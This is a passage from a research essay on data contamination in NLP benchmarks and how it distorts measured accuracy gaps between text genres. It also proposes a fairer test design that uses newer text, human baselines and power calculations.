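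At low thresholds, much of MultiNLI counted as contaminated, but the estimated gain from contamination was close to zero. Madaan and colleagues suspect that most of the overlap comes from the public premises. The evidence comes from the larger model, because the smaller one did no better than chance on MultiNLI and so had no inflated score to detect. The researchers used only the development pairs from the seen genres, so they did not test whether contamination affects the gap between seen and unseen genres.

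Other datasets show clearer signs of contamination. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) tested seven models with STAMP, a method that uses paraphrases of the test data to detect whether a model was trained on the original. STAMP flagged 67.9% of the model-language pairs for PAWS-X, a multilingual test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

For Flores, a translation dataset, STAMP flagged only 1.2% of combinations, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at the threshold used. Earlier methods based on matching text had flagged all seven models. The results may differ because the methods detect different things, since a model can have seen a text without scoring higher on it.

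A negative result from a contamination test is not conclusive either. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that most methods look for complete, unaltered test sets and can miss partial or modified copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which altered test examples raised scores almost as much as clean in-domain data. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) points out that copies of the benchmark's training set are also a concern when researchers claim that a prompted model has seen few or no examples of the task.

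Contamination can make the gap between genres look larger or smaller. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and it has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions, regardless of their difficulty. Its measured accuracy is then

a + m(1 − a)

If m is the same in both genres, the measured gap is (1 − m) times the true gap. The table gives an example with true accuracies of 90% in one genre and 80% in the other.

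| Answers the model has memorised | Accuracy in genre 1 | Accuracy in genre 2 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Half in both genres | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Half in genre 1 only | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Half in genre 2 only | 90 | 90 | 0 |

MultiNLI's development labels for seen and unseen genres became public together, so if a model's training data includes one set, it probably includes the other, and the measured accuracy gap is too small. Comparing the old SQuAD questions with new questions about Reddit posts would make the gap too large, because the model could have memorised answers only to the old questions.

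### A test that would still work

A fair test of current models would use text written after their training data ends, with every genre drawn from the same period. *Beyond the Black Box* describes studies that did this with competition problems. The same people would write and label the questions in every genre, using one set of instructions and as much context as the models get. Researchers would report invalid outputs separately from wrong answers.

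Testing on two unseen genres would not be enough to answer this question. *ESNLIR* (2025), a Spanish NLI dataset, includes two genres with no training examples. A fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa model scored 73.5% on one, clinical text, and 59.7% on the other, talks. These were its best and worst results across eight genres, so an experiment with only one of them could have suggested that the model does well or badly on unseen genres, depending on which one it used.

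Each genre should also cover several topics. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) uses a topic model to divide texts into those close to a given topic and those far from it. A similar division could show whether a model has trouble with the way people write reviews or with the products they review.

People would have to answer the same questions as the models. If M is a model's score, H is the human score, and S and T are two genres, the model's extra loss is

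(M_S − M_T) − (H_S − H_T)

This removes differences in difficulty that affect people and models equally. At an accuracy near 90%, detecting a two-point difference between genres with 80% power takes about 3,500 questions per genre, while a five-point difference takes fewer than 600. Testing whether the ranking of models holds in other genres would also require many models of different quality.

Several studies meet some of these conditions.

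| Study | Genres | Same procedure throughout | Text newer than current models' training data | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD replication, 2020 | Four sources | Yes | No | For each source |
| Shaik and colleagues, 2025 | Three research fields | Yes, with different annotators | No | Agreement only |
| Magomere and colleagues, 2025 | Three | Mostly, with two hypothesis writers | No | Agreement only |
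| Levine and Zeldes, 2025 | 16 | Yes | No | Agreement, not by genre |
| Gessler and Zeldes, 2026 | 16 | Yes | No | None |

GUM may be the easiest to adapt because its team adds documents every year. Researchers could test models on recently written additions before publishing the annotations, but they would need far more than two documents per genre.

Even new fundraising letters resemble old ones, so this design would measure how well performance in one genre predicts performance in another, but not how a model performs on a genre missing from its training data. To measure that, researchers would have to train one model on a corpus that includes the genre and another on the same corpus without it, then compare them on that genre. This would be expensive, and small models might not be informative. The 8-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained still scored at about chance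 on MultiNLI after two trillion tokens.
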